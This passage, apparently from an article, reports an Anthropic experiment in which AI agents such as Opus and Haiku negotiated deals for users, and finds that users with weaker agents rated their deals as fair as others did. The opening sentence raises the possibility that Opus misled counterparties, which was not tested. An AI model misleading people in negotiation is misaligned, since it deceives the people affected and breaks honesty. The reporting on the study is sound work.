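Anthropic did not test whether Opus misled anyone, so the gap may come from ordinary bargaining skill, though a user loses the same amount either way. The agents also learned little from the interviews about what people needed, and one bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

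The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people represented by Opus. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the two mixed runs and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku did, a split that could easily be chance. Someone who sees one finished deal cannot know what another agent would have got, but Anthropic could measure the difference because it had run the same market several times.
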